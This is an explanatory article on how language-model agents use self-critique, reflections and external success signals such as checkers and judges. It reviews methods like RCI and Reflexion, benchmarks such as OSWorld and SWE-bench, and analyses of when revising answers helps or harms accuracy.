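# Learning from feedback in language-model agents: self-critique and success signals

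## How agents attempt computer tasks and where feedback comes from

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, operates a computer one step at a time. The model receives an instruction in ordinary language, picks an action such as clicking, typing, running a command or writing code, and uses the result to pick the next one. These agents fill in forms, edit spreadsheets and repair software, but they still fail often enough that researchers have put a lot of work into improving them. An agent can criticise and revise its own work, which requires only extra computation. It can also learn from outside information about whether it completed the task, but somebody has to supply that information. Much of the research is about how much self-criticism can help when the outside information is missing.

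### One attempt, step by step

*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) uses the example of an agent that has to forward Bob's email to Alice. The model starts with the instruction and an observation of the screen, either a screenshot or the web page's HTML, which shows an inbox. It may first write a plan (open Bob's email, press forward, enter Alice's address, send). This plan is still too vague to execute, so Kim and colleagues add a separate reasoning step to match "the email from Bob" to a particular element on the page. The agent then clicks the heading of Bob's message, the page changes, and the model receives the new page as its next observation. The loop repeats until the model issues a stop or reaches its step limit. The complete run, from instruction to stop, is one attempt, also called a trajectory, episode or rollout.

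Suppose Bob has sent two emails and the agent forwards the wrong one. Every click worked and the page shows a confirmation, so catching the mistake requires some other signal.

In self-critique, the model rereads its own plan and actions and writes an assessment of them. If it then revises its answer without new information from outside the model, researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. A reflection is an account the model writes after the attempt, covering what went wrong or right and what to do next time, such as checking the date before opening a message.

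A success signal, by contrast, is information from outside the model about whether the task was done. It can come from a checker, a program that tests for success. Here, the checker is a script that looks in the sent folder for the right message to Alice. The signal can also come from a judge, a model that reads the record of the attempt, or sometimes only the last screenshot, and decides whether the task was done. A judge built on the same model as the agent is a borderline case, since it may miss the same errors as the agent.

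Checkers and judges both return a verdict of pass or fail, and an agent can also judge its own attempt. Verdicts can be wrong. A judge gives a false positive if it sees the confirmation and passes the attempt with the wrong email. It gives a false negative if it fails a correct attempt because the confirmation vanished before the screenshot.

An oracle label is a benchmark's correct answer or success test when experimenters use it to steer the agent as well as to score it. Kim and colleagues used oracle labels in a side experiment on arithmetic and common-sense questions. The model could revise each answer up to twice, and the loop ended as soon as the answer matched the benchmark's. The model never saw the correct answer, but the stopping rule prevented it from changing an answer that was already right. No such label is available when an agent works in someone's real inbox.

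### Source, timing and effect

Papers call all of this "feedback," but it varies in where the information comes from, when it arrives, and what it changes.

Feedback can come from the model itself, from the environment's responses or from a test of success. Environment responses are the easiest of these to misclassify. If the agent types a name where the mail program needs an address, or mistypes the name of an existing file in a terminal, it gets an error message. This information comes from outside the model and takes no extra work to collect, but each message concerns only one action. Forwarding the wrong email triggers no error, so an agent can receive feedback throughout an attempt and still have no success signal.

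The timing of feedback matters because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. A critique made before the agent sends the email can prevent a mistake, but it can be based only on the instruction and the current page. A critique made after the attempt can use far more evidence, but it helps only if the agent gets another try or meets a similar task later.

Feedback may change only the agent's current answer or plan. It may also produce text that the agent saves and rereads at the start of another attempt, or change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set by training and determine the model's behaviour. Saved text is easy to inspect and delete, and it has no effect unless it is included in the model's input. Changing the weights requires the means to train the model, and the change affects every later task, whether it helps or harms.

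The table compares the main methods on these questions. Kim and colleagues' Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI) has a model find problems in its output and then rewrite it. Reflexion, also from 2023, has an agent write a reflection after a failed attempt and read it before the next one. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, which trains a model to be more likely to do what earned reward (a success signal used in training). It compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

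| Method | Where the information comes from | When it arrives | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticising and revising a plan (RCI) | The model | Before acting | The current plan or action |
| Reacting to errors and page changes | The environment's responses | During the attempt | The next action |
| Retrying after a failed verdict | A checker, a judge or the agent itself | After the attempt | Whether the agent tries again |
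| Retrying with a reflection (Reflexion) | A verdict, plus the model's account of the failure | After the attempt | Text for the next attempt at the same task |
| Keeping lessons | Past attempts, with or without verdicts | After the attempt | Text for other tasks |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | A success signal, used as reward | After a group of attempts | The model's weights |

Some rows mix sources, which tends to cause confusion. Reflexion looks like pure self-critique because the model writes the reflection, but something must first establish that the attempt failed.

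### Why success tests are scarce

Desktop software rarely exposes a clear indicator that a user's task is complete, as Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*. Unlike a video game, which keeps score, a mail program has no built-in function that reports whether the right message went to Alice. Somebody has to write the test, and usually a new one for each task.

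The developer must also set up the environment in which the test runs. The email errand needs an inbox that contains both of Bob's messages and looks the same at the start of every attempt. Other tasks need spreadsheets with plausible contents, a browser history or a half-finished calendar. The evidence of success may not appear on the screen. Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenComputer* that it can be in file contents, metadata or application settings, so each task often needs its own inspection code.

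*OpenComputer* is an attempt to automate this labour, and its design gives a fair idea of how much there is. For each of 33 desktop applications, an AI agent writes a program that can query the application's internal state, with 17.7 separate query commands on average. The agent tests those commands against the running application and repairs the ones that fail. Then another agent carries out about fifteen calibration tasks per application, and the system compares the checker's verdicts with those of a language-model evaluator to find remaining bugs in the checker. All this yields 1,000 tasks with an average of 6.9 checks each. To score an attempt, the system starts a fresh virtual desktop, lets the agent work from screenshots until it stops or runs out of steps, tries to save any open work, and runs the checks. The reward is the fraction that pass:

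R = N_pass / N_total

In the email errand, an attempt that forwards the wrong text might still earn credit for choosing the right recipient and sending the message. Partial credit can therefore make an agent look more successful than it is. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 earned an average reward of 88.4% on these tasks but fully completed 68.3% of them.

Even a thousand checkers cover only the tasks that people or programs created for them. A real user makes a request once, on a machine with its own files and settings, and nobody writes a test for it. A judge is the obvious fallback. Sumyk and Kosovan assembled 7,560 task descriptions across three operating systems and, for training, replaced checkers with a judge that sees only the instruction and the final screenshot. Task descriptions are easy to produce, but they still needed true success labels on a separate set of tasks to estimate how often the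 judge was wrong.

Money does not solve the problem either. OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (October 2026) describes a partnership with a maker of contract-management software to turn its workflows into tasks for training and evaluation. OpenAI says it is working directly with a small number of such firms because they understand the workflows best, which suggests that knowing what counts as a finished job takes specialist knowledge.

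Agents that came before language models also took a lot of work to train for each task. Researchers trained neural networks from scratch to predict clicks and keystrokes from screenshots or the structure of a web page. Some networks learned by imitating recorded human demonstrations. Others learned by reinforcement, using a reward function that a programmer wrote for each task, and the strongest systems combined the two methods. This worked well on many individual tasks. According to Kim and colleagues, however, it took tens of thousands of demonstrations per task, and nobody had shown that such a system could learn a new task from a few examples. Language models removed most of this work, because a model trained on a great deal of text can make a reasonable attempt at a task it wasn't specifically trained for. Finding out whether the attempt succeeded is still as hard as it was before.

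### The benchmarks

Researchers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a success test for each. Most of the evidence on self-critique and success signals comes from six benchmarks.

MiniWoB++ is a collection of small simulated web pages, with tasks that range from clicking a button to multi-step work such as handling email. Code in each page computes whether the agent succeeded. ALFWorld is a text-based household simulation in which the agent types commands to do tasks such as finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on a desk. The simulator checks whether the objects ended up in the required state. WebShop is a mock online store where the agent reads a shopper's request and buys a product. The score depends on how well the product's attributes, options and price match the request. WebArena uses working websites that researchers host themselves, including a shop,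 a forum and a code-sharing site. Its scripts compare the agent's answer with a reference or inspect the site's state afterwards. These four matter now mainly because the experiments of 2023 and 2024 relied on them, and scores from that period are weak evidence of how well current models perform.

OSWorld tests agents on a full desktop. Its 369 tasks run on a live Ubuntu machine and cover files, spreadsheets, creative software and settings, and scripts check the resulting state. According to gentic.news' *Claude Opus 4.8*, a July 2025 rebuild called OSWorld-Verified fixed more than 300 bugs in the tasks, and people score 72.4%. Agents now score well above that. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results up to 7 August, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and an agent framework from the company Intelligence Indeed, which can also act by running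 code, at 90.2%. Some 2026 papers, including Sumyk and Kosovan's, still put the best agents at about 60%, which is a year out of date, since the same leaderboard has a 60.8% result from August 2025.

OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor, leaves agents more room to improve. Its 108 workflows take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, and its scripts test an average of 27 checkpoints per task. As of late November 2026, Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first, with 77.9% of checkpoints reached and 41.7% of tasks fully completed, though Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading for that run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a partial-completion score of 72.6% for that model; Steel.dev notes that the run used only the benchmark's offline tasks. The gap between partial and full completion is wide for every model with both scores reported. Typically, an agent completes most of a long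 job but misses one requirement. Self-critique has difficulty with this kind of failure because nearly everything in the record of the attempt looks right.

SWE-bench tests software repair. Each task is a real problem report from one of twelve open-source Python projects. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the procedure for the 500-task version that human reviewers screened. The agent receives the code and the report, then edits the code, which is tested with unit tests the agent does not see. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the fix broke nothing else. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5% and Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%.

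By then those figures had lost much of their meaning. In February, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting the score. It had audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, could not solve reliably, and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the human fixes or problem texts from memory. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

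OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken too. Many of the faults are again over-strict tests, which produce false negatives. Other tests are so thin that an incomplete fix passes. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that projects would not accept many of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that pass SWE-bench's tests. METR asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review changes that had passed.

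Success signals are easiest to get in coding, since programmers write tests anyway, but even there a checker's result only approximates what the user wanted. FrontierCode 2.0, a newer benchmark, therefore measures whether a change is good enough to merge. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the highest in Anthropic's launch comparison of November 2026.

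## Critiquing and revising a plan before acting

In Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), a 2023 method by Kim and colleagues, the model critiques its plan before the first click, while the plan is still easy to change. It then adjusts each action to fit the current page and the commands the agent accepts.

### From a rough plan to a permitted command

Kim and colleagues use one language model, with different prompts, to choose an action in three stages. In task grounding, the model writes a plan that suits the instruction. In state grounding, it ties the plan's next step to something on the page. In agent grounding, it rewrites that step as a command that the program controlling the mouse and keyboard can execute.

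The worked example is a simulated terminal in which the agent has to delete a file whose name ends in .rb. The model's first plan is to type "rm [filename]" (rm removes a file) and then press enter. The model is then prompted to find problems with this plan. It generates the criticism that the plan doesn't give the file's name, and that the agent can't delete the file without knowing it. Finally, the model is prompted to improve the plan based on that criticism. The new plan is to type ls, which lists files, and then the rm command, pressing enter after each.

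The improved plan still contains the placeholder "[filename]", because the terminal was empty and showed no filenames. The agent runs ls, which lists the files. The next action in the plan is to type "rm [filename]". Given the state-grounding prompt to consider the output on the page, the model changes this action to "rm code.rb". The agent-grounding prompt then requires a single instruction that matches one of the regular expressions (text patterns) defining the permitted commands. The model returns the instruction to type "rm code.rb", which the agent executes.

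The model critiques the plan explicitly. It writes down what is wrong, and that text goes into the prompt for the rewrite. In the two later stages the critique is implicit. The prompt includes something to take into account, and the model revises its action without first stating a fault. An implicit critique is hard to tell apart from simply giving the model more information. In the terminal example, self-critique contributed the ls command, and the environment returned the listing that contained the missing file name.

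One explicit round of critique and revision was enough to plan most tasks, and repeating the state-grounding step did not change the success rate. The agent-grounding step repeats until the command is executable, up to three times. The plan takes three model calls (draft, critique, rewrite), and each action takes about three more, or five if the agent-grounding step reaches its limit.

### The MiniWoB++ experiment

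Kim and colleagues ran the agent on 55 MiniWoB++ tasks, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The agent received only the HTML of each page and could click elements and type. The prompt included two or three demonstrations of the task, which guided the model without changing its weights. If the agent's command still couldn't be executed after the formatting loop, the attempt failed immediately.

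The RCI agent averaged about 91% across the tasks with GPT-3.5, and about 94% with GPT-4 on some of them, which was strong for 2023. It scored 41% higher than WebN-T5-3B, a language model fine-tuned on 12,000 expert demonstrations. Kim and colleagues also compared it with composites of the best published score on each task, one composite for each style of training. RCI beat the supervised composite by 37 percentage points and the reinforcement-learning composite by 27. Its lead over the composite of systems that used both methods was less than one point, too small to mean much.

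One individual system, CC-Net, still outperformed RCI. CC-Net combined imitation of human demonstrations with reinforcement learning, and in some tasks it "typed" by picking a text from a predefined dictionary. If the dictionary contained the right text, CC-Net only had to select it and couldn't misspell it or get it slightly wrong, whereas RCI had to produce every string itself. RCI outperformed a version of CC-Net without the dictionary by 6%. CC-Net's lead over RCI is odd, because a composite of the best combined systems fell just short of RCI; the averages probably don't cover the same tasks or typing methods. The comparison without the dictionary is fairer for open-ended typing, but it doesn't establish that self-critique beats reinforcement learning, because the two systems were built on very different models.

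RCI used 120 times fewer demonstrations than WebN-T5-3B and 11,000 times fewer than CC-Net. CC-Net's demonstrations came from 77 people who recorded about 6,300 hours of work on 104 tasks. That is 23,076 demonstrations per task on average, compared with two or three for RCI. RCI therefore greatly reduces the work of recording demonstrations, but these ratios leave out the enormous amount of text used to train GPT-3.5 and the several model calls RCI makes per action.

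Kim and colleagues tested the three stages with an ablation, which means rerunning a system with one part removed. The stages contributed about equally overall. Task grounding helped most on tasks with long plans, such as ticking many checkboxes, and state grounding was crucial in the terminal task, where the starting page doesn't contain enough information to finish. Removing agent grounding cut success on the simpler tasks by 60%, so much of RCI's benefit on easy tasks came from getting commands into the right format.

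In this ablation, Kim and colleagues removed task grounding by removing the whole plan, so the model chose actions directly from the page. They didn't compare a criticised plan with an uncriticised one, so the drop shows that planning helps, but not how much of that help came from criticising the plan.

The agent did badly on three kinds of task. Some need a long sequence of decisions, such as guessing a number from hints. Others need several steps of reasoning, such as tic-tac-toe, where the model did not think ahead. The rest depend on how the page looks, such as counting shapes, which an agent that reads only HTML can't see. Rereading a plan doesn't help if the necessary fact isn't in the model's input. The paper also lists a search-engine task among the long-horizon failures, although its results table gives that task a perfect score.

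### What "without a reward function" means

Kim and colleagues wrote in their conference slides, "No reward function is needed!" For the computer tasks, this is correct in a narrow sense. The agent was not trained on the benchmark's reward and never sees it while working, and the reward is used only for scoring.

However, the agent received task-specific help in other forms. The demonstrations are examples of the same task it is about to do, and whoever supplied them had to know what a correct run looks like. A program stops the final loop when a command matches a permitted pattern, which is a check from outside the model, though only of format. Kim and colleagues also chose the limit of three loops because it worked best on MiniWoB++, so success scores shaped the design.

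The underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been trained with rewards through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers. According to the slides, this training was crucial. The older GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow instructions, struggled to complete the tasks. RCI is convenient because it removes the need to write a new reward function for each task, but it doesn't give the agent a way to check the result of an action, such as whether it deleted the right file.

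### Doing without demonstrations

*A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent, built on Google's PaLM 2, that works without demonstrations. The agent plans every action it can carry out on the current screen in one go, executes them, and plans again when the screen changes. It doesn't criticise the plan before executing it. If the attempt fails, the model looks for the earliest mistake, suggests a replacement action, and tries the task again.

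The newer agent's first attempts involve no critique, so they are the useful comparison with RCI. On 16 tasks that need several actions on one screen, they succeeded 95.3% of the time, against 96.1% for RCI. The models differ, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that plan critique adds little where the whole task is visible from the start. On 11 tasks spread over several screens, the first attempts succeeded 73.5% of the time, against 85.8% for RCI. With up to five attempts, the newer agent reached 87.3%.

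Those extra attempts depended on external feedback. The agent reflects after signals such as "no change" (the page is the same as before), "exception" (the action couldn't run) and "failed". A program can detect an unchanged page outside the benchmark too, but "failed" comes from the benchmark's own evaluation. The improvement from 73.5% to 87.3% is therefore evidence for retrying with a success signal, not for unaided self-critique.

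Li and colleagues also found reasons to discount the earlier scores. They inspected 13 multi-screen tasks by hand, and in five of them the HTML already contained material that a user would see only after clicking, so RCI's agent could read it in advance. RCI's version of a social-media task also limited the page to three to six candidate posts. On that kind of task without the limit, the newer agent's completion rate was 80% with fewer than ten candidates and 40% with ten or more.

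Planning a whole screen at once also required far fewer calls. Across its successful first attempts at one large checkbox task, the agent needed 24 planning calls, while a planner that decides one action at a time would have needed 234.

### Critics trained for the job

If a model is a poor critic of its own work, another model might do better. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Lighthouse of Language*, separate acting from critiquing. An actor proposes five candidate actions at each step. For each one, a critic writes whether it helps with the task, whether it is allowed and whether it wastes effort, then grades it and suggests a revision. The actor reads all five critiques and writes the action it will execute.

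They tested this in WebShop and two text-based environments, ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and TextCraft (crafting items from Minecraft recipes). The actor and the critic were both versions of Llama-3-8B, a small 2024 model from Meta. The table gives scores out of 100, first for the off-the-shelf actor and then for an actor fine-tuned on expert attempts. The numerical scorer is a model that rates how closely each candidate action matches what an expert would do but doesn't write advice.

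| Source of feedback | Off-the-shelf actor, WebShop | Off-the-shelf actor, average of three | Fine-tuned actor, WebShop | Fine-tuned actor, average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | 12.7 | 76.1 | 51.7 |
| The actor itself | 1.5 | 10.2 | 50.2 | 34.1 |
| Numerical scorer | 30.4 | 23.6 | 74.0 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4o as critic | 17.8 | 32.3 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| Trained critic | 56.8 | 61.4 | 74.7 | 62.2 |

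Self-critique made both actors worse on average. It raised the off-the-shelf actor's TextCraft score from 10 to 19 but reduced its already low WebShop score to nearly zero. The trained critic raised the same actor's score from 12.7 to 61.4, a very large effect for a model of the same size.

Most of that gain disappears once the actor has been fine-tuned on the tasks. The trained critic then added about ten points on average, all of it from ScienceWorld and TextCraft. On WebShop, every kind of critique lowered the fine-tuned actor's score, and GPT-4o's lowered it by 20 points. A general-purpose model can be far stronger than the actor overall and still give it bad advice about a task the actor has practised.

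The trained critic's skill also depends on success signals. Yang and colleagues built its training data by having GPT-4 write critiques with access to an expert's attempt at the same task, and they kept only critiques from attempts that earned full reward. GPT-4o, used as a rival critic, had no such training, so the comparison is partly between a critic trained on these environments and one that wasn't. According to the paper, 350 of its ScienceWorld training tasks came from that environment's test set, which makes the gain there harder to interpret.

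Critics for graphical interfaces have few mistakes to learn from because recorded attempts mostly show correct actions. A critic trained only on correct actions can't learn to recognize a wrong click. *OS-Oracle* (2025) uses existing recordings to simulate typical failures, such as by replacing the correct element on the screen with another, and pairs these with the original actions as positive examples.

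Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Look Before You Leap*, argue for using such a critic before each action because mistakes accumulate and some, such as deletions and payments, are irreversible. *VisCritic* (2026) mainly compares the real screens before and after an action, but it can also evaluate actions in advance. In this optional mode, another model predicts the next screen for each candidate action, and the critic scores the predicted results and chooses the best.

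Judging an action before it is taken may be only slightly less accurate than judging it afterward. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a critic that judged proposed actions agreed with human experts on 88.7% of 200 sampled steps. Another critic, which also saw the resulting screen, agreed on 90.6%, a difference of about four steps. The critics had slightly different tasks, since the first judged whether an action was reasonable and the second judged whether it worked. With either critic, disagreements would add up over a long task. At 88.7% agreement, the critic and the experts would disagree on about two steps in a twenty-step attempt.

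### What critique adds inside a desktop agent

*WorldGUI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed ablation on desktop software. Its benchmark has 611 tasks in ten applications. Most tasks start from an unusual state, with the job half done or an irrelevant menu open. A plan that assumes a fresh start quickly goes wrong. For example, if the first step is to open a menu that is already open, the click closes it.

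The agent has three critique modules. One criticises and corrects the plan. Another checks the screen before each step and decides whether to execute, skip or rewrite it. The last evaluates each action afterwards and can trigger up to three corrections. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the full agent solved 26.0% of the tasks, compared with 8.5% for an agent that only plans and acts. Success fell to 18.5% without the plan critic, to 19.8% without the check before each step, and to 9.7% without the evaluation afterwards.

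An agent that made both of the earlier checks but didn't look at the result did barely better than one that made no checks. Plan critique seems to help here only when the agent can also see that an action went wrong and fix it. Even then, the gain could come from extra tries rather than good criticism, because the corrections let the agent act more often and Zhao and colleagues didn't give the plain agent the same budget. Both agents had subtitles from an instructional video. Without the video, the full agent's success on a subset of five applications fell from 42.9% to 28.6%, so the agent relied on a human's explanation for much of its planning. A later version with GPT-5.1 solved 45.8%, compared with 85.3% for people.

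*Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) tests agents on interfaces that keep changing. A component for following those changes raised accuracy from 15.1% to 17.4%, and a module that reflects on progress raised it to 20.8%. Refining individual actions brought only a marginal gain. The paper's explanation is that so much else can go wrong in a long attempt that a slightly better click has little effect on the outcome. This is plausible and fits the *WorldGUI* numbers, where improving an action in advance also helped less than checking the attempt's progress.

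The main drawback of critiquing and revising plans is the time it takes. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) timed Agent S2, a desktop agent that uses a large model to plan and reflect, and found that planning and reflection took 76% to 96% of the time on each task. Planning took the larger share, but reflection ran at every step. GTA1, an agent that generates several candidate plans and then judges them, spent 91% to 96% of its time on planning and judging. Yang and colleagues' scheme is also slow because it generates eleven pieces of text for one action (five candidates, five critiques and a final choice).

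Zhao and colleagues report a smaller slowdown. Their agent took 130 seconds and Agent S2 took 109, even though their agent executed 24 steps and Agent S2 only nine. The comparison covers one Windows settings task on one computer, so it is weak evidence about the general case.

### What a builder should watch for

A model asked to find problems tends to report some. When Kim and colleagues removed the oracle labels from their reasoning experiments, the model began to find fault with correct answers. In an agent, this can replace a good click with a bad one, and the WebShop results show how much that hurts performance when the agent was already competent. The obvious precaution is to run the same tasks without the critic, but surprisingly few papers do this with an equal number of model calls.

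Critics also make the opposite mistake and accept flawed work. *DeepPresenter* (2026), which describes a system for making slide presentations, warns that an agent tends to justify its work and accept its flaws when it judges that work in the context that produced it. The system therefore uses a critic with a separate context, which sees the rendered slide and names specific defects, such as text with too little contrast. Using a different model as the critic may also help. In the experiments on changing interfaces, using one model for both roles worked worse than using two, and the reflections often just repeated the acting model's reasoning. Sometimes the reflections recommended stopping, but the agent continued.

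Repeated revision can also fail to correct a mistake. Li and colleagues found that a model given a note about its mistake could make the same mistake again, or alternate between two wrong actions from earlier attempts. Telling it not to was unreliable. Enforcing the correction in code worked better. The program made the agent take the suggested action at the relevant step, and removed the identifiers of elements the agent had clicked in error so that the model could no longer select them. Removing identifiers worked only for clicks, so the agent could still alternate between two wrong typing actions.

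*Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026) uses ordinary rules to decide when to call a critic. After each step, a program checks for repeated observations, actions with no effect and aimless movement between pages. It calls the critic only when these signs pass a threshold, and the critic must respond with a short list of executable actions. This avoids critiquing every step, but it misses an agent that follows a wrong plan without showing these signs.

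The same system checks each action against the list of currently valid ones before running it, repairs small mismatches and discards the rest. This check takes little compute and catches many errors, as RCI's results on easy tasks suggest, but it doesn't test whether a valid action is the right one. In the terminal task, "rm notes.txt" fits the permitted pattern as well as "rm code.rb" does, so RCI's final loop would accept it. Before a deletion or a payment, the agent needs a check that compares the file or the payee with the user's instruction.

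## Deciding whether to keep a revision

Once a model has criticised its answer and written a new one, it has to choose between the two. An agent handling a real inbox can rely only on the model's own judgement. In several early experiments, researchers used the benchmark's answer key to choose, which made self-correction look much more useful than it later turned out to be.

### The stopping rule behind the early gains

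Kim and colleagues tested RCI on eight sets of reasoning questions as well as on computer tasks. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 77.95% to 85.43%. But these runs used oracle labels, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Kim and colleagues disclosed this and gave the results without labels in an appendix. Without labels, GSM8K accuracy fell to 72.83%, about five points below the starting level. On CommonSenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, accuracy rose from 64.56% to 68.11% with labels and dropped to 46.06% without them. They write that revision without labels matched the first answers on half of the benchmarks, but in their table accuracy fell on seven of the eight, though on one of those by less than half a point.

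Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, ran this kind of loop with and without labels. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with its feedback in the prompt, for up to two rounds. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, which the models had to recall from memory in this experiment.

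| Model and benchmark | First answer | Revised with labels | Revised without labels, one round | Revised without labels, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
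| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rose with labels but was lower after two rounds without them. GPT-4's drop on GSM8K was 13 questions out of 200, so its exact size doesn't mean much. The direction is more convincing because GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also lost accuracy, and none of the three review prompts Huang and colleagues tried on them produced a gain.

Even with labels, GPT-3.5 improved only slightly more on CommonSenseQA than it would have by guessing. The questions have five options, and the model got 24.2% of them wrong at first. Two blind guesses among the four remaining options would correct half of those errors and raise accuracy to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached by reviewing its answers.

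Huang and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time on GSM8K. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. They conclude that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

### Recovery, harm and the break-even point

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, separates the two effects of revision. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that it repairs, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose a model answers a fraction *a* of the questions correctly at first. Revision can repair only the remaining 1 − *a*, and it can spoil only the fraction *a*, so:

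change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

If an oracle label stops the loop once the answer is right, the harm rate is zero because the model never revises a right answer. Accuracy then can't fall, even if the model revises by writing random words. A gain under this rule is therefore not evidence that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, an ability it needs when it has no labels.

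Without labels, revision helps only if the initial accuracy is below a break-even point:

break-even accuracy = recovery rate / (recovery rate + harm rate)

Meta's Llama-3.1-70B initially answered 2,921 of the 3,270 questions correctly (89.3%) on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about short passages. When it revised its answers, it corrected 122 of the 349 wrong ones (35.0%) and changed 159 of the right ones to wrong ones (5.4%). At those rates, revision breaks even when initial accuracy is 0.350 / (0.350 + 0.054), or about 87%. The model started slightly above that, so revising led to a net loss of 37 correct answers and lowered accuracy by 1.1 points. If oracle labels had been used to keep the right answers unchanged, revision would have raised accuracy by 3.7 points.

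The table applies the same calculation to four of Zhang's results. The last model is a smaller one trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

| Model and benchmark | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | +1.7 |
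| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 |

The two Llama models have the same recovery rate, but the smaller one changes right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often. It still gains 25.5 points because it started with few right answers. Olmo corrects a smaller share of its mistakes than Llama-3.1-70B but does better overall because it keeps its right answers.

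Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Accepting every revision lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models with BoolQ results, 10 of the 28 with GSM8K results and 9 of the 26 with Corr2Cause results.

Some of the Corr2Cause gains may have little to do with finding mistakes. Three models scored exactly 84.77% at first, which suggests that they gave the same answer to nearly every question and that about 85% of the correct answers are "no". The revision prompt asked whether the premises really supported the claim. Qwen3-Coder-30B's score rose from 56.1% to 83.7% after this prompt, and most of that gain could have come from answering "no" more often.

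### Unequal budgets and weak first prompts

Huang and colleagues also objected to the early evaluations because self-correction uses more model calls than a single answer. In their experiments, the first answer took one call, one round of review and revision took three, and two rounds took five. Using more calls on a question usually helps, so a self-correction method should have to beat other uses of the same number of calls.

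An alternative that takes little compute is self-consistency, which means asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Huang and colleagues compared it on GSM8K with multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model read each other's answers and revise their own. Debate was more accurate than a single GPT-3.5 answer, but a majority vote over the same number of responses was more accurate still. The single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Three copies reached 83.2% after one round of debate (six responses) and 83.0% after two (nine responses), while majority voting reached 85.3% with six responses and 88.2% with nine.

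The remaining objection concerned the first prompt. One task used to test Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its output, was to write a text that included 20 to 30 given concepts. Self-Refine raised coverage of the concepts from 44.0% to 67.0%, but the first prompt didn't clearly say that all of them had to appear, whereas the feedback step looked for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues added that requirement to the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% after one call. Revising those texts with Self-Refine lowered coverage to 75.1% and brought the total to seven calls.

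Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, turned these objections into tests for the whole literature. They call a design unrealistic if it uses information that is unavailable in practice, such as the correct answer, and unfair if the resources available to the reviser could have produced a better first answer. A system that searches the web only to check its answer is unfair, because it could have searched before answering. Running code to find its bugs is fair, because the model has to write the code before it can run it.

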